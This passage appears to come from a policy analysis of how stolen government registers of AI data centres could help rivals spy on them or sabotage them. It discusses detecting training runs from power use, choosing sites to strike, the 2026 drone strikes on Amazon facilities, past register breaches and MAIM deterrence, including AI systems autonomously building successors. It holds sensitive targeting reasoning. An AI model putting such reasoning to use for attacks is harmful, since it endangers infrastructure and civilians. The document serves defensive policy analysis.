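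Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole data centre's power supply could detect the rhythm of a training run. They simulated five-minute recordings of sites where the main job was either training or inference, with several smaller training jobs in the background. A real run's rhythm drifts, for example when an overheated chip slows all the others, so they used a method that follows the frequency as it changes. It detected at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the inference recordings. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted substantially.

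Other researchers have measured real chips at much closer range. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the built-in counters on Nvidia chips for power and other measurements.

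| Study | What it measured | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulated recordings | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% correct in separating training, inference and other work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip | Recordings of 15 to 60 seconds | 98.2% correct on average |

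Under continuous monitoring, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that is only doing inference, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Across 20 such sites, it would produce about 58 a day. An observer would have to combine results from many periods before concluding that a run had begun. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that their method detects a regular cycle, which other machinery can produce, and that nobody has yet tested the method on a real site with many chips.

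All three methods are meant for inspectors. A foreign intelligence service will rarely have a meter on a rival's power supply, and satellites cannot detect second-to-second changes in electricity use. The chip counters would be even less useful, because a spy who could read them would already be inside the operator's systems, where the workload log shows more directly when a training run began.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that telling workloads apart by power use would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to hide them. Newer results are encouraging for sites that are not hiding anything, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their computations grow more alike. RL already mixes the two, because the model must generate many answers for the training process to score. Kimpson and colleagues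 simulated regular training, fine-tuning and inference, so their detection rate may not apply to a run like the one OpenAI restarted in August.

A rival is more likely to have slower and weaker evidence, such as a jump in a site's total power demand. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centres in which training machines reached their peak power together, leaving about 3% of the supply free for more machines, compared with about 21% for inference. A site that suddenly uses nearly all its power may therefore be training, but it may also be serving many customers.

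A stolen notice would make such evidence much more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jump in demand occurs in 80% of the weeks when a large run starts and in 20% of other weeks. If a site starts one large run a year, the chance in any given week is about 2%. After a jump in demand, it rises to only:

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 8%

Now suppose that the developer's answers to officials name the site and the planned week, and that plans like this go ahead on time half the time. The same jump in that week raises the chance to:

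(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

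## Choosing sites for sabotage or attack

A state that knows where and when a rival's training run will begin must still decide whether attacking the site would achieve anything. That depends on how much of the rival's capacity the site holds, what the rival uses it for, and how soon the work could move elsewhere. A planner would also consider who else an attack would harm and how the rival would respond.

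### What an address leaves open

Registers answer the question about capacity best, since a cluster register lists each site's computing power.

It is harder to learn what a site does. Tenant names would help where officials collect them, as would a training-run notice if the developer named the site in it. Both go out of date quickly, since a developer can train a model on a set of chips one month and use them to answer customers' questions the next. Companies guard military use most closely. The Intercept (2026) reports that Amazon has cloud sites exclusively for the Pentagon, whose locations are not public.

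How soon work could move to another site depends on whether it is inference or training. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that inference runs better near its users, because distance adds delay, while training depends far less on location. A developer that kept copies of a half-trained model's weights at another site could therefore resume training there, but only if a large enough cluster was free. Brookings also describes training clusters as costly and slow to replace. A register could show that other large clusters exist, but not whether they have spare capacity, and no published scheme has a field for backup copies.

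Ranking sites by their registered computing power can therefore put them in the wrong order. In the 20-site example, a large site holds 15% of the country's computing power. If four fifths of its work could move to spare machines elsewhere within days, an attack would interrupt only 3% of the national total for longer than a few days. If another site holds 5% and runs a single training job that no other cluster is free to take over, an attack there would interrupt the whole 5%, even though the register shows the first site as three times as large.

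Cloud data centres often serve banks, shops and public services as well as AI developers, but a tenant list would name only the direct customers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that most states do not know in any detail which critical services depend on which cloud facilities, so a register stolen from one of them could not supply that detail.

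The victim's response depends on its leaders and allies, how many people die, and whether it can tell who was responsible, none of which a register records.

| Planner's question | Fields that would help | What the register would still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How much capacity does the site hold? | Computing power or chip count | How much of it is idle |
| What does the rival use it for? | Tenant or end user; training-run notice | The job running today |
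| How soon could the work move? | Other sites and the links between them | Spare time, backup copies, contracts |
| Who else would an attack harm? | Tenant, in part | Everyone who relies on the tenants |
| How would the victim respond? | None | Everything |

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026

Iran has already chosen data centres as targets. In the first days of March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that one had landed near a third in Bahrain (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from Just Security, leaves open whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. Iran's campaign is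 believed to be the first time a state has deliberately attacked data centres from the air (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

The damage interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Chan described the disruption as localized and limited compared with the worldwide outages from earlier software faults at Amazon. But Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and Just Security found the UAE sites still disrupted on 11 March. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* quoted a later notice in which Amazon said its UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications.

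Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted by Chan, said Amazon generally arranges its services so that losing one data centre matters little, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. Asia Society points out that Gulf states require sensitive public-sector data to stay within their borders, which limited where some customers could move their operations. A register of chips and clusters would not include these restrictions, but the laws are public.

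Iranian media said the attackers wanted "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy forces. Taken at face value, this means Iran did not know their role when it attacked. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE sites, and highly unlikely that it knew whether the United States or Israel used them for military work. RUSI suggests that Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place for investment, hurt American technology companies and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Iran would have welcomed any military effect but could not have counted on one.

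Nobody has shown publicly that American forces used these sites. The Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, according to Just Security, though an official could have authorized an exception.

There is also no public evidence that Iran used secret information to choose the sites, and it probably needed none. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, but Chapple called them massive facilities that are hard to hide. Most of the aims RUSI suggests required only a large data centre with a famous American owner. Iran could have learned from an accurate tenant list whether a strike was likely to affect American forces. If the list had included no military customers, Iran would still have had its other reasons to attack.

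The case is an imperfect guide to frontier clusters because these sites served ordinary cloud customers. An attacker that wanted to stop a particular training run would care much more about who was using which machines.

Iran later claimed further attacks on Amazon in Bahrain. In a statement carried by NDTV, the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said they had destroyed an "intelligence data centre" that helped the American army. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* relays a Bloomberg report that European satellite images showed damage at two sites but not how extensive it was. Such images also cannot show whether any military work stopped.

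Tenant information would also matter to a state that wanted to obey the law of war. Just Security explains that an attacker may strike a data centre only if the site makes an effective contribution to military action and its loss offers a definite military advantage. The attacker must establish this beforehand, and the prevailing view is that, if in doubt, it must treat the site as civilian. Having once trained a model that the military now uses does not make a site a lawful target. If the enemy keeps copies of its data at several sites, destroying one offers little advantage, which makes harm to civilians harder to justify. A stolen register might therefore persuade a law-abiding state to spare a site with no military tenant, or give it grounds to strike a site it would otherwise have left alone.

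### A model of rivalry over AI

Clancy and Naugle (2026) try to describe more generally why states might attack one another's data centres. Their paper, *AI Sovereignty*, examines how far countries control their own AI and how they compete over it. Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US Department of Energy.

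Clancy and Naugle's model is a diagram in which arrows connect quantities that raise or lower one another. Cabinets of AI servers make up data centres, and data centres make up a national total. Growth depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and Clancy and Naugle expect it to be fast at first and then level off as any of these runs short. A state can respond by increasing its own supplies or by trying to reduce its rival's, through economic, diplomatic, cyber or military means. They conclude that this could lead to an AI arms race, and that data centres become strategic targets as AI becomes an instrument of national power. They note that Cold War states kept target lists of aircraft, airfields and missile silos.

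An AI register could serve as the start of such a list, but if the model is right, a count of chips would be a poor guide to how much output a country would lose in an attack. A country with more chips than it can power would lose little output if it lost some of them, at least until it had more electricity.

The model cannot show how likely such attacks are. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that states may use military measures to control access to it. They cite the March strikes as examples of actual attacks on data centres. The arrows in the model have no numerical strengths, so it cannot be used to determine which shortage matters most, let alone to rank sites. Clancy and Naugle call the model preliminary and plan a numerical simulation. They leave out future gains in AI efficiency and data poisoning, the corruption of the material an AI model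 learns from.

The figures collected for the simulation include a speed of 4 × 10^15 operations per second for each H100, about four times its dense speed on 16-bit numbers. Anyone who combined that figure with a register that measures computing power in standard H100-equivalents would overstate the country's total about fourfold.

### Descriptions of security measures

The descriptions of physical and cyber protections in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft may be the most harmful of all the fields in these schemes if stolen. Such details are rarely public, and a full account also reveals the gaps in a company's protections. BIS would have asked every company about the same topics, so a thief could have compared the answers and looked for valuable models with weak protection.

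Insurance records show how information collected to prevent losses can help an attacker. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how a factory is built, what it contains and how badly a fire would damage it. During the Second World War, US intelligence officers studied insurers' files on industrial sites for the same facts. Such files could describe the inside of a building, which an aerial photograph could not. Their effect on the choice of targets is harder to establish, because planners also had photographs, prisoners' accounts and agents' reports.

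In its Federal Register notice, the government said it asked for such descriptions because it expected military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software to depend increasingly on these models, and hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. Officials wanted to know which models were secure enough to build into defence products, and whether the government needed to act on the rest. The department may still hold some companies' descriptions from its January 2024 survey.

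IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that this is an especially important time to improve protection, because operators are building at an unprecedented rate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) makes the same case much more strongly. Its publisher, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on the security implications of AI. Harris and Harris spent a year on the study, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data-centre executives, and inspected data-centre security with former special forces operators.

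They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. They also found that American data centres relied on Chinese-made parts, which China could tamper with or deliver late. They recommended building security into new data centres from the start. Edouard Harris told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that dozens of existing sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level.

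Outsiders cannot check much of this. The study quotes many of its interviewees anonymously, and the public version omits the most sensitive passages and randomizes the length of the gaps, presumably to stop readers guessing what was removed. Perrigo reports the study's claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, but the public version omits the details readers would need to judge this claim. It is also unclear how many data centres the team visited, since the study uses the plural and Perrigo mentions only one.

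OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated. But Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told him that Chinese attackers had a clear advantage over American AI companies' defences. Both comments date from 2025, and the companies may have improved their security since.

Harris and Harris published their conclusion that data centres are vulnerable but withheld the details of particular attacks, evidently because they thought them more dangerous. A file of security descriptions would contain such details.

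If China has already penetrated the companies on the register deeply, stealing it would give China less than it might seem, because China could already read many of those companies' security documents. The register would tell China more about companies that had kept its spies out. It would also help a rival with a weaker intelligence service more than it would help China.

The harm also depends on the kind of attack and on how much detail companies give in their answers. The draft was concerned with tampering during training and theft of the weights, so the answers would matter much more to a spy or a saboteur than to a state attacking with missiles. Chan notes that the guards, fences and cameras at Amazon's data centres are meant to keep out intruders and could not stop a missile. The draft left the form of the answers to later instructions from BIS. If a company wrote only a single line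 naming the security standard it follows, that would not help any attacker much.

Whether a government should ask depends largely on what it does with the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of suffering successful sabotage. If officials study its description and get the gaps closed, the chance falls to 6%. If a rival steals the description as well, the chance is 12%. With p as the probability of theft:

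chance of sabotage = 0.06 × (1 − p) + 0.12 × p = 0.06 + 0.06p

The result stays below 10% as long as p is less than two thirds, so asking is worthwhile even with a fairly leaky ministry. But if officials merely file the description, asking can only do harm, because the chance of sabotage stays at 10% unless there is a theft, which raises it.

Officials could get much of the benefit without keeping the details if an inspector read the description at the company's premises and the register recorded only the date and whether the site had passed. A thief would still learn which sites had failed, so the results would need better protection than the addresses.

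## What earlier thefts of government registers gave the thief

The United States has already kept a central file describing security at chemical plants, and in January 2024 an intruder got into the system that held it. Other intruders have reached a federal list of dams, the personnel records of millions of government workers, and computers at the Commerce Department, which would probably hold any American register of AI clusters. Officials confirmed a theft in some of these cases, but in others they could say only that an intruder might have seen or copied the files. The claim that China was behind the dams case comes from unnamed officials in a press report.

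### Chemical plants, 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps other federal agencies protect their networks. It also ran an anti-terrorism programme for chemical plants, which answered the programme's questions through an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool.

According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the system held surveys from all sites with more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical. Each survey gave the site's name and address, the quantity and concentration of the chemical, and the type of container. High-risk sites also sent a vulnerability assessment, which could include the location of security features, and a plan describing their barriers, alarms and computer protections. They submitted the names of people seeking access to restricted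 areas so that officials could check for links to terrorism. A cluster register that included the security questions from the Commerce Department's 2024 draft would hold similar information.

The intruder apparently had access for two days. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied data or got beyond the device where the break-in began. But DHS told Congress in an April 2024 notice that, because the old system gave investigators little to go on, CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Exfiltration means copying data out of a system. Grassley (2025), a US senator, attached the notice to a letter demanding more information. CISA had encrypted the personal data, and although copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment, it believed the intruder could not have seen them. In March 2025 Grassley was still asking whether the forensic work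 was complete, and nobody had publicly established a theft or ruled one out.

DHS had not identified the intruder either. It said the tactics were consistent with earlier warnings about state-sponsored groups, which is a weak basis for blaming any particular state.

The department also told Congress that much of the information on the sites, unlike the names, might be available from public sources. That is plausible for a plant's address but hard to believe for the location of its alarms. DHS rated only the risk to the 506,191 people whose details were in the system, which it called "moderate". CISA offered them 18 months of identity protection. The government took on that expense whether or not the intruder had gained anything.

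CISA had stopped collecting those names in July 2023 but still held them six months later. The Commerce Department could likewise keep the answers that AI companies gave it in early 2024 after they have served their original purpose. CISA was unusually well prepared. On 19 January it had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same software, and its director later wrote that CISA had quickly followed the order too. The intrusion still began four days after the order, so a ministry with less expertise should not expect to do better.

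The comparison with AI clusters is weaker here because the likely thieves differ. CISA's programme was meant to stop terrorists, who have few other ways to learn about a plant's defences, while a rival state may already have informants inside an AI company. But an AI register as short as the one planned in 2024 would be easier to exploit than the chemical file, which a thief would have had to search for the important plants.

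### Dams, 2013

The US Army Corps of Engineers keeps the National Inventory of Dams. Normand's 2023 report for Congress, *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role*, counts more than 91,000 entries. After the September 2001 attacks, the government withheld most information about the condition of dams and what would happen if they failed. In 2013, the restricted fields included the nearest town, its distance from the dam and a rating called "downstream hazard potential", according to Nextgov's *NOAA Considers Whether to Ax Employee Accused of Breaching Army Dam Files* (2014).

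In May 2013 the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, reported that a user believed to be from China had hacked the inventory, citing unnamed officials familiar with intelligence reports. The Corps' spokesman confirmed only that access, including to sensitive fields, "was given to an unauthorized individual" in January 2013, and that the Corps had revoked it. Nextgov's *Ultimate fear* (2013) noted that he would not corroborate the other details. Taken literally, his statement means that the Corps let the person in by mistake. It does not establish whether the person copied any data or was from China.

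A prosecution the following year is a reason to be careful with such attributions. In October 2014 federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, for allegedly taking restricted fields from the same inventory in May 2012. The indictment mentioned no foreign power, but a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit told Nextgov that espionage for one was "the clear inference". The FBI would not say whether her case was connected to the 2013 incident. Prosecutors dropped all the charges about a week before the trial, according to Fox News' *Judge OKs dismissal of charges against weather service worker*. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, later announced a settlement in her favour. It said the accusations rested on her use of an office-wide shared password to open a database relevant to her work.

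The government has since published most of what it was protecting. Waihalana's *National Inventory of Dams Available to the Public* (2019) describes the first step, when the Corps let anyone download data and see the hazard ratings but kept the assessments of each dam's condition for approved officials. In November 2021 it lifted its restrictions on those assessments. Two months later it put flood maps online for most of its own dams, showing which areas would flood if a dam failed. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Full transparency* said the Corps wanted to be more open with these maps, which local emergency services now use in their exercises.

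Alabama and Illinois still do not publicly report the condition of their dams, and Texas does not publicly report hazard ratings. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Key national dam database gets major upgrade* reports that its staff looked up several condition assessments on the new site and found them "not available". If the restricted fields in 2013 included the Texas ratings, a thief's old copy could still contain information the public cannot get. Otherwise, the value of the restricted fields fell sharply in 2019 and again in 2021, when anyone could download newer versions.

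Normand acknowledges that publishing flood maps could show an attacker which dams would do the most harm if they failed. The Corps evidently decided that the need to inform people living below the dams outweighed that risk. That argument has no close equivalent for AI clusters. Neighbours of a data centre may want to know its water and electricity use, but learning who rents the chips or when a training run begins would do little to make them safer. Governments are therefore less likely to make a stolen cluster register worthless by publishing it themselves.

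Dams also change far more slowly than AI clusters. A list of AI clusters from 2013 would be useless today, but a copy of the dam inventory from that year would still be a good guide to where American dams are, because only about 4,700 of the dams now listed, or 5%, were built since 2000.

### Personnel files, 2014 and 2015

Intruders stole files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the background checks that the government runs before it trusts someone with secrets. The House Oversight Committee's staff report *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) blames a "foreign adversary", which press reports usually identify as China.

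OPM found and removed one intruder in May 2014 without realizing that another was still at work. The thieves took the background files by early August 2014 and fingerprints in March 2015, according to the security news site Dark Reading. The background files covered 21.5 million people. Computer Weekly's *Basic security could have prevented OPM breach says report* counts 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, plus 4.2 million personnel records from a related breach. Many of the background files described a person's family, health, finances and past homes and jobs.

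Even in this case, the committee's staff concluded that the country "will never know with complete certainty" which documents the thieves had copied, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The first signs of an intruder dated from 2012, and OPM had kept poor records of activity on its network.

A foreign spy service could have learned some of these facts about a few individuals by watching them or searching public records. It could not have done so for 21.5 million people, so the public alternative was close to nothing. The file was also nearly complete, which made the missing names informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embassy has 90 real diplomats and 10 intelligence officers posing as diplomats. The stolen file contains 98% of the diplomats but only 10% of the intelligence officers, because their own agency keeps their records.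 A thief who compares the file with the embassy's staff list would find 1.8 diplomats missing on average, and 9 intelligence officers. The chance that a missing person is an intelligence officer is then:

9 ÷ (9 + 1.8) ≈ 83%

With a random half of the same file, about 46 diplomats and 9.5 intelligence officers would be missing, and the chance would fall to:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 45.9) ≈ 17%

The value to the thief therefore depends heavily on having the whole file, as it would with a cluster register.

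The committee's staff predicted that the loss would harm American counterintelligence "for at least a generation to come". Robinson (2016), in *The final word on the OPM breach?*, points out that the staff worked for the committee's Republican majority and that Democrats rejected at least some of the findings. Press reports citing unnamed former officials have since claimed that China used stolen personal data to identify American intelligence officers abroad, but the US government is not known to have publicly confirmed a particular case.

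Personal records stay useful much longer than most of the data in a cluster register would. Fingerprints never change, and a debt or an illness from 2014 may still matter ten years later to someone trying to recruit an official.

### Intrusions into the Commerce Department

BIS, the export-control agency that would have received the AI companies' notices, had an intruder in its network in 2006. Jarrell (2007) reported the Commerce Department's findings to Congress in *Statement for the Record*. On 13 July 2006, a senior BIS official could not log in to his computer. By mid-August, investigators had found 33 infected machines, all but one belonging to the bureau.

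Investigators searched the previous eight months of network records but did not find out when the intrusion began. Jarrell testified that BIS had no evidence of losing any data, although one infected computer appeared to have been preparing files to send out when staff isolated it. The intruders therefore had confirmed access and may have stolen data. The attack seemed to come from servers in China, but that does not show who controlled them, and Jarrell named no culprit in his testimony.

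BIS responded by separating its export-control system from the computers its staff used for the internet. That may have made its databases safer, but it did not protect email outside the bureau.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations through Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China. The board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, based this on several sources, including Microsoft. The group read the official and personal email of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and of the US ambassador to China. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

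The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft, so the secretary's email could have been stolen even if the Commerce Department had run its own computers perfectly. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, partly because it had paid for a more expensive licence with more detailed records of who had opened each mailbox. Microsoft then identified the other 21 organizations.

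Raimondo's mailbox could not have held any AI company's notice when it was hacked, because the order that called for these notices came only in October 2023. But the 2024 draft would have had companies email their plans to BIS, so a spy with access to the right mailbox could have read them without reaching a database. These two intrusions are a good reason to use a separate system from the start.

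The 2006 and 2023 cases show that foreign intelligence services had reason to be interested in the department long before anyone proposed a register of AI clusters. They do not show how well the department protects its files today, because the first is 20 years old and the second involved a weakness in a supplier's service.

### What is known about how thieves used the files

The table compares the five cases. Under "Public alternative" it gives what an outsider could have learned about the same subjects at the time.

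| Case | Contents | Confirmed loss | Public alternative | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, 2024 | Site surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans, 506,191 people's details | None; possible access | Some facts about sites, probably little about their security | None |
| Dams, 2013 | Dam records, including restricted fields | Access confirmed, copying not | Little for the restricted fields; most of them public since 2021 | None |
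| OPM, 2014–15 | Background checks, personnel records, fingerprints | Yes, full extent unknown | Almost none | Press claims, none officially confirmed |
| BIS, 2006 | Computers of the export-control bureau | None; 33 machines infected | Unknown | None |
| Commerce secretary, 2023 | Official and personal email | Yes, the intruders read it | Almost none | None |

The last column is weak evidence that the thieves gained little, because a spy service that uses a stolen file well will try to hide both the theft and the use. Britain kept secret for almost 30 years that it had read German ciphers in the Second World War.

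How much silence reveals depends on the kind of use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a thief used a file to recruit informants, and that the public would hear of this within ten years only 10% of the time. After ten years without news, the chance that it happened is still:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Now suppose that the thief might instead have used the file to sabotage a site, and that the public would learn of that 90% of the time. Ten years without news would reduce the chance from 50% to:

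(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

No known attack on a dam or chemical plant relied on these files. That is therefore reasonable evidence that no such attack has happened, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the files were used for spying.

An attack on the kind of site a stolen list covers may have nothing to do with the theft. In 2016 US prosecutors charged an Iranian over access to the control system of the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, in August and September 2013, months after the intrusion into the dams inventory. According to Normand, the attackers could have operated the dam's gate remotely if workers had not disconnected it for maintenance. The case has no known link to the inventory intrusion, which press reports had blamed on China.

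A state might also keep a list of sites for a war that may never come. Dmitri Alperovitch, then at the security company CrowdStrike, told Nextgov in 2014 that America's enemies would want information on dams to use "in case of a military conflict". If a rival copied the inventory for that purpose, years of peace would not show how useful the copy was.

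## Stolen registers and deterrence by threat of sabotage

Even a rival that would prefer never to attack a data centre could use a stolen register to make threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that relies on such threats, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's project if that project is close to building superintelligence, because waiting could leave the government at the rival's mercy. If every government expects this, none should dare to race for sole control of the technology.

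### What MAIM proposes

Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival's project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Espionage comes first because a state must know which project to disrupt.

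*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments should not depend on spies alone. A state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help it avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding forces. It also suggests that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing the developer's secrets. It recommends building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

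The threat deters a rival only if the state making it can do all of the following:

1. see the dangerous project
2. recognize in time that it is dangerous
3. disable it for long enough to matter
4. convince the rival that it would do so
5. avoid a war that nobody can control

### Seeing a project and recognizing the danger

A stolen register would help a rival most by showing the location and computing power of clusters, including mid-sized ones that satellites may miss. A training-run notice might also connect a cluster with a particular developer. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, so a rival could find the largest ones without stealing anything. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think that concealed data centres, or training spread over many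 sites, could still let a project develop in relative secrecy. A civilian register would probably leave out any project that its own government was hiding.

It is harder to tell from a register when a developer is close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, data centres and computing power may not show this, because progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took far less computing infrastructure to develop than leading American models and surprised senior US officials in January 2025. An American agency with a perfect copy of a Chinese chip register would probably have been surprised too.

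Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and respond by sabotaging what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design until China had already won. A register that listed tenants or intended uses could prevent the first mistake but would not help with the second.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals should watch in particular for "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible route to dominance and a clear reason for sabotage. None of the registers proposed so far has a field for it. Training-run notices could miss its early stages, because the models doing the research would already be trained and would run on chips that the register already lists. The developer would send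 a new notice only when it planned to train a successor in a run large enough to require one. The red-team results in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft would come closer to revealing it, since they describe what a model can do.

David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, thinks a recursion could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years. If Abecassis is right, it could start and finish between two quarterly notices. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement to hold back AI development as a game between a leader and a follower. It calculates the follower's response window as its catch-up time minus the delay in implementing a response. With an invented catch-up time of nine months and a delay of six, the window would be three months, and a state that had stolen the register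 could lose all three waiting for the next quarterly notice.

### Disabling it for long enough

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he and two RAND Corporation colleagues had earlier, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the hardware costs billions of dollars and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without ending a project if it slows the rival or pushes it towards less risky methods.

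The 20-site example gives a rough idea of how much a register would add. Suppose that an attack disables four sites, the victim repairs none of them, and new chips keep arriving elsewhere as planned. If f is the share of computing power lost and g is the yearly growth factor, the stock after t years, compared with the stock just before the attack, is:

g^t − f

It returns to its old level when g^t = 1 + f. At the growth rate calculated earlier, 2.44 times a year, this takes:

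with the register (f = 0.60): ln 1.60 ÷ ln 2.44 ≈ 0.53 years, or 6.3 months

with open sources only (f = 0.475): ln 1.475 ÷ ln 2.44 ≈ 0.44 years, or 5.2 months

The theft gives the attacker about one extra month. The theft would matter much more if the site that open sources missed held the only training run the attacker cared about. The victim could also recover faster by giving its surviving chips to its leading developer. If that developer had been using 15% of the country's computing power, the surviving 40% would be more than enough, although it would be hard to use 16 small sites as one.

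### Being believed without starting a war

Wildeford and Delaney see credibility as the biggest problem with threatening sabotage. In 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders knew this, they could ignore China's threats. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter even when nobody has specified exactly what would cause it to be carried out. They add that a state could prove it was serious by starting with small acts of sabotage.

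Some American specialists take sabotage seriously as an option. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the former US official Jacob Stokes discusses what the United States could do if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human reasoning. He considers sabotage and cyberattacks first because they might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option.

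A stolen register would do little to make a threat of sabotage more credible, because the victim mostly doubts the rival's willingness to attack, not its knowledge. For the register to strengthen the threat at all, the thief would have to reveal some of it, and the victim could then look for the spy and reschedule its training runs. Addresses are safer to reveal because data centres cannot move, but the victim probably assumes that rivals already know where the largest ones are. Iran, whose drones had hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates but did not strike it, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Lack of the address was probably not why Iran held back.

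Even a believable threat could end in a war that neither side wanted. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other with near-paranoia and no clear sign shows when the danger has become critical. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM will depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. An attacker with an accurate register could avoid consumer services and sites near cities, but the register would not show how the victim would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks its AI infrastructure. Rivals would then know more about the consequences of an attack, and would be less willing to carry out a MAIM threat.

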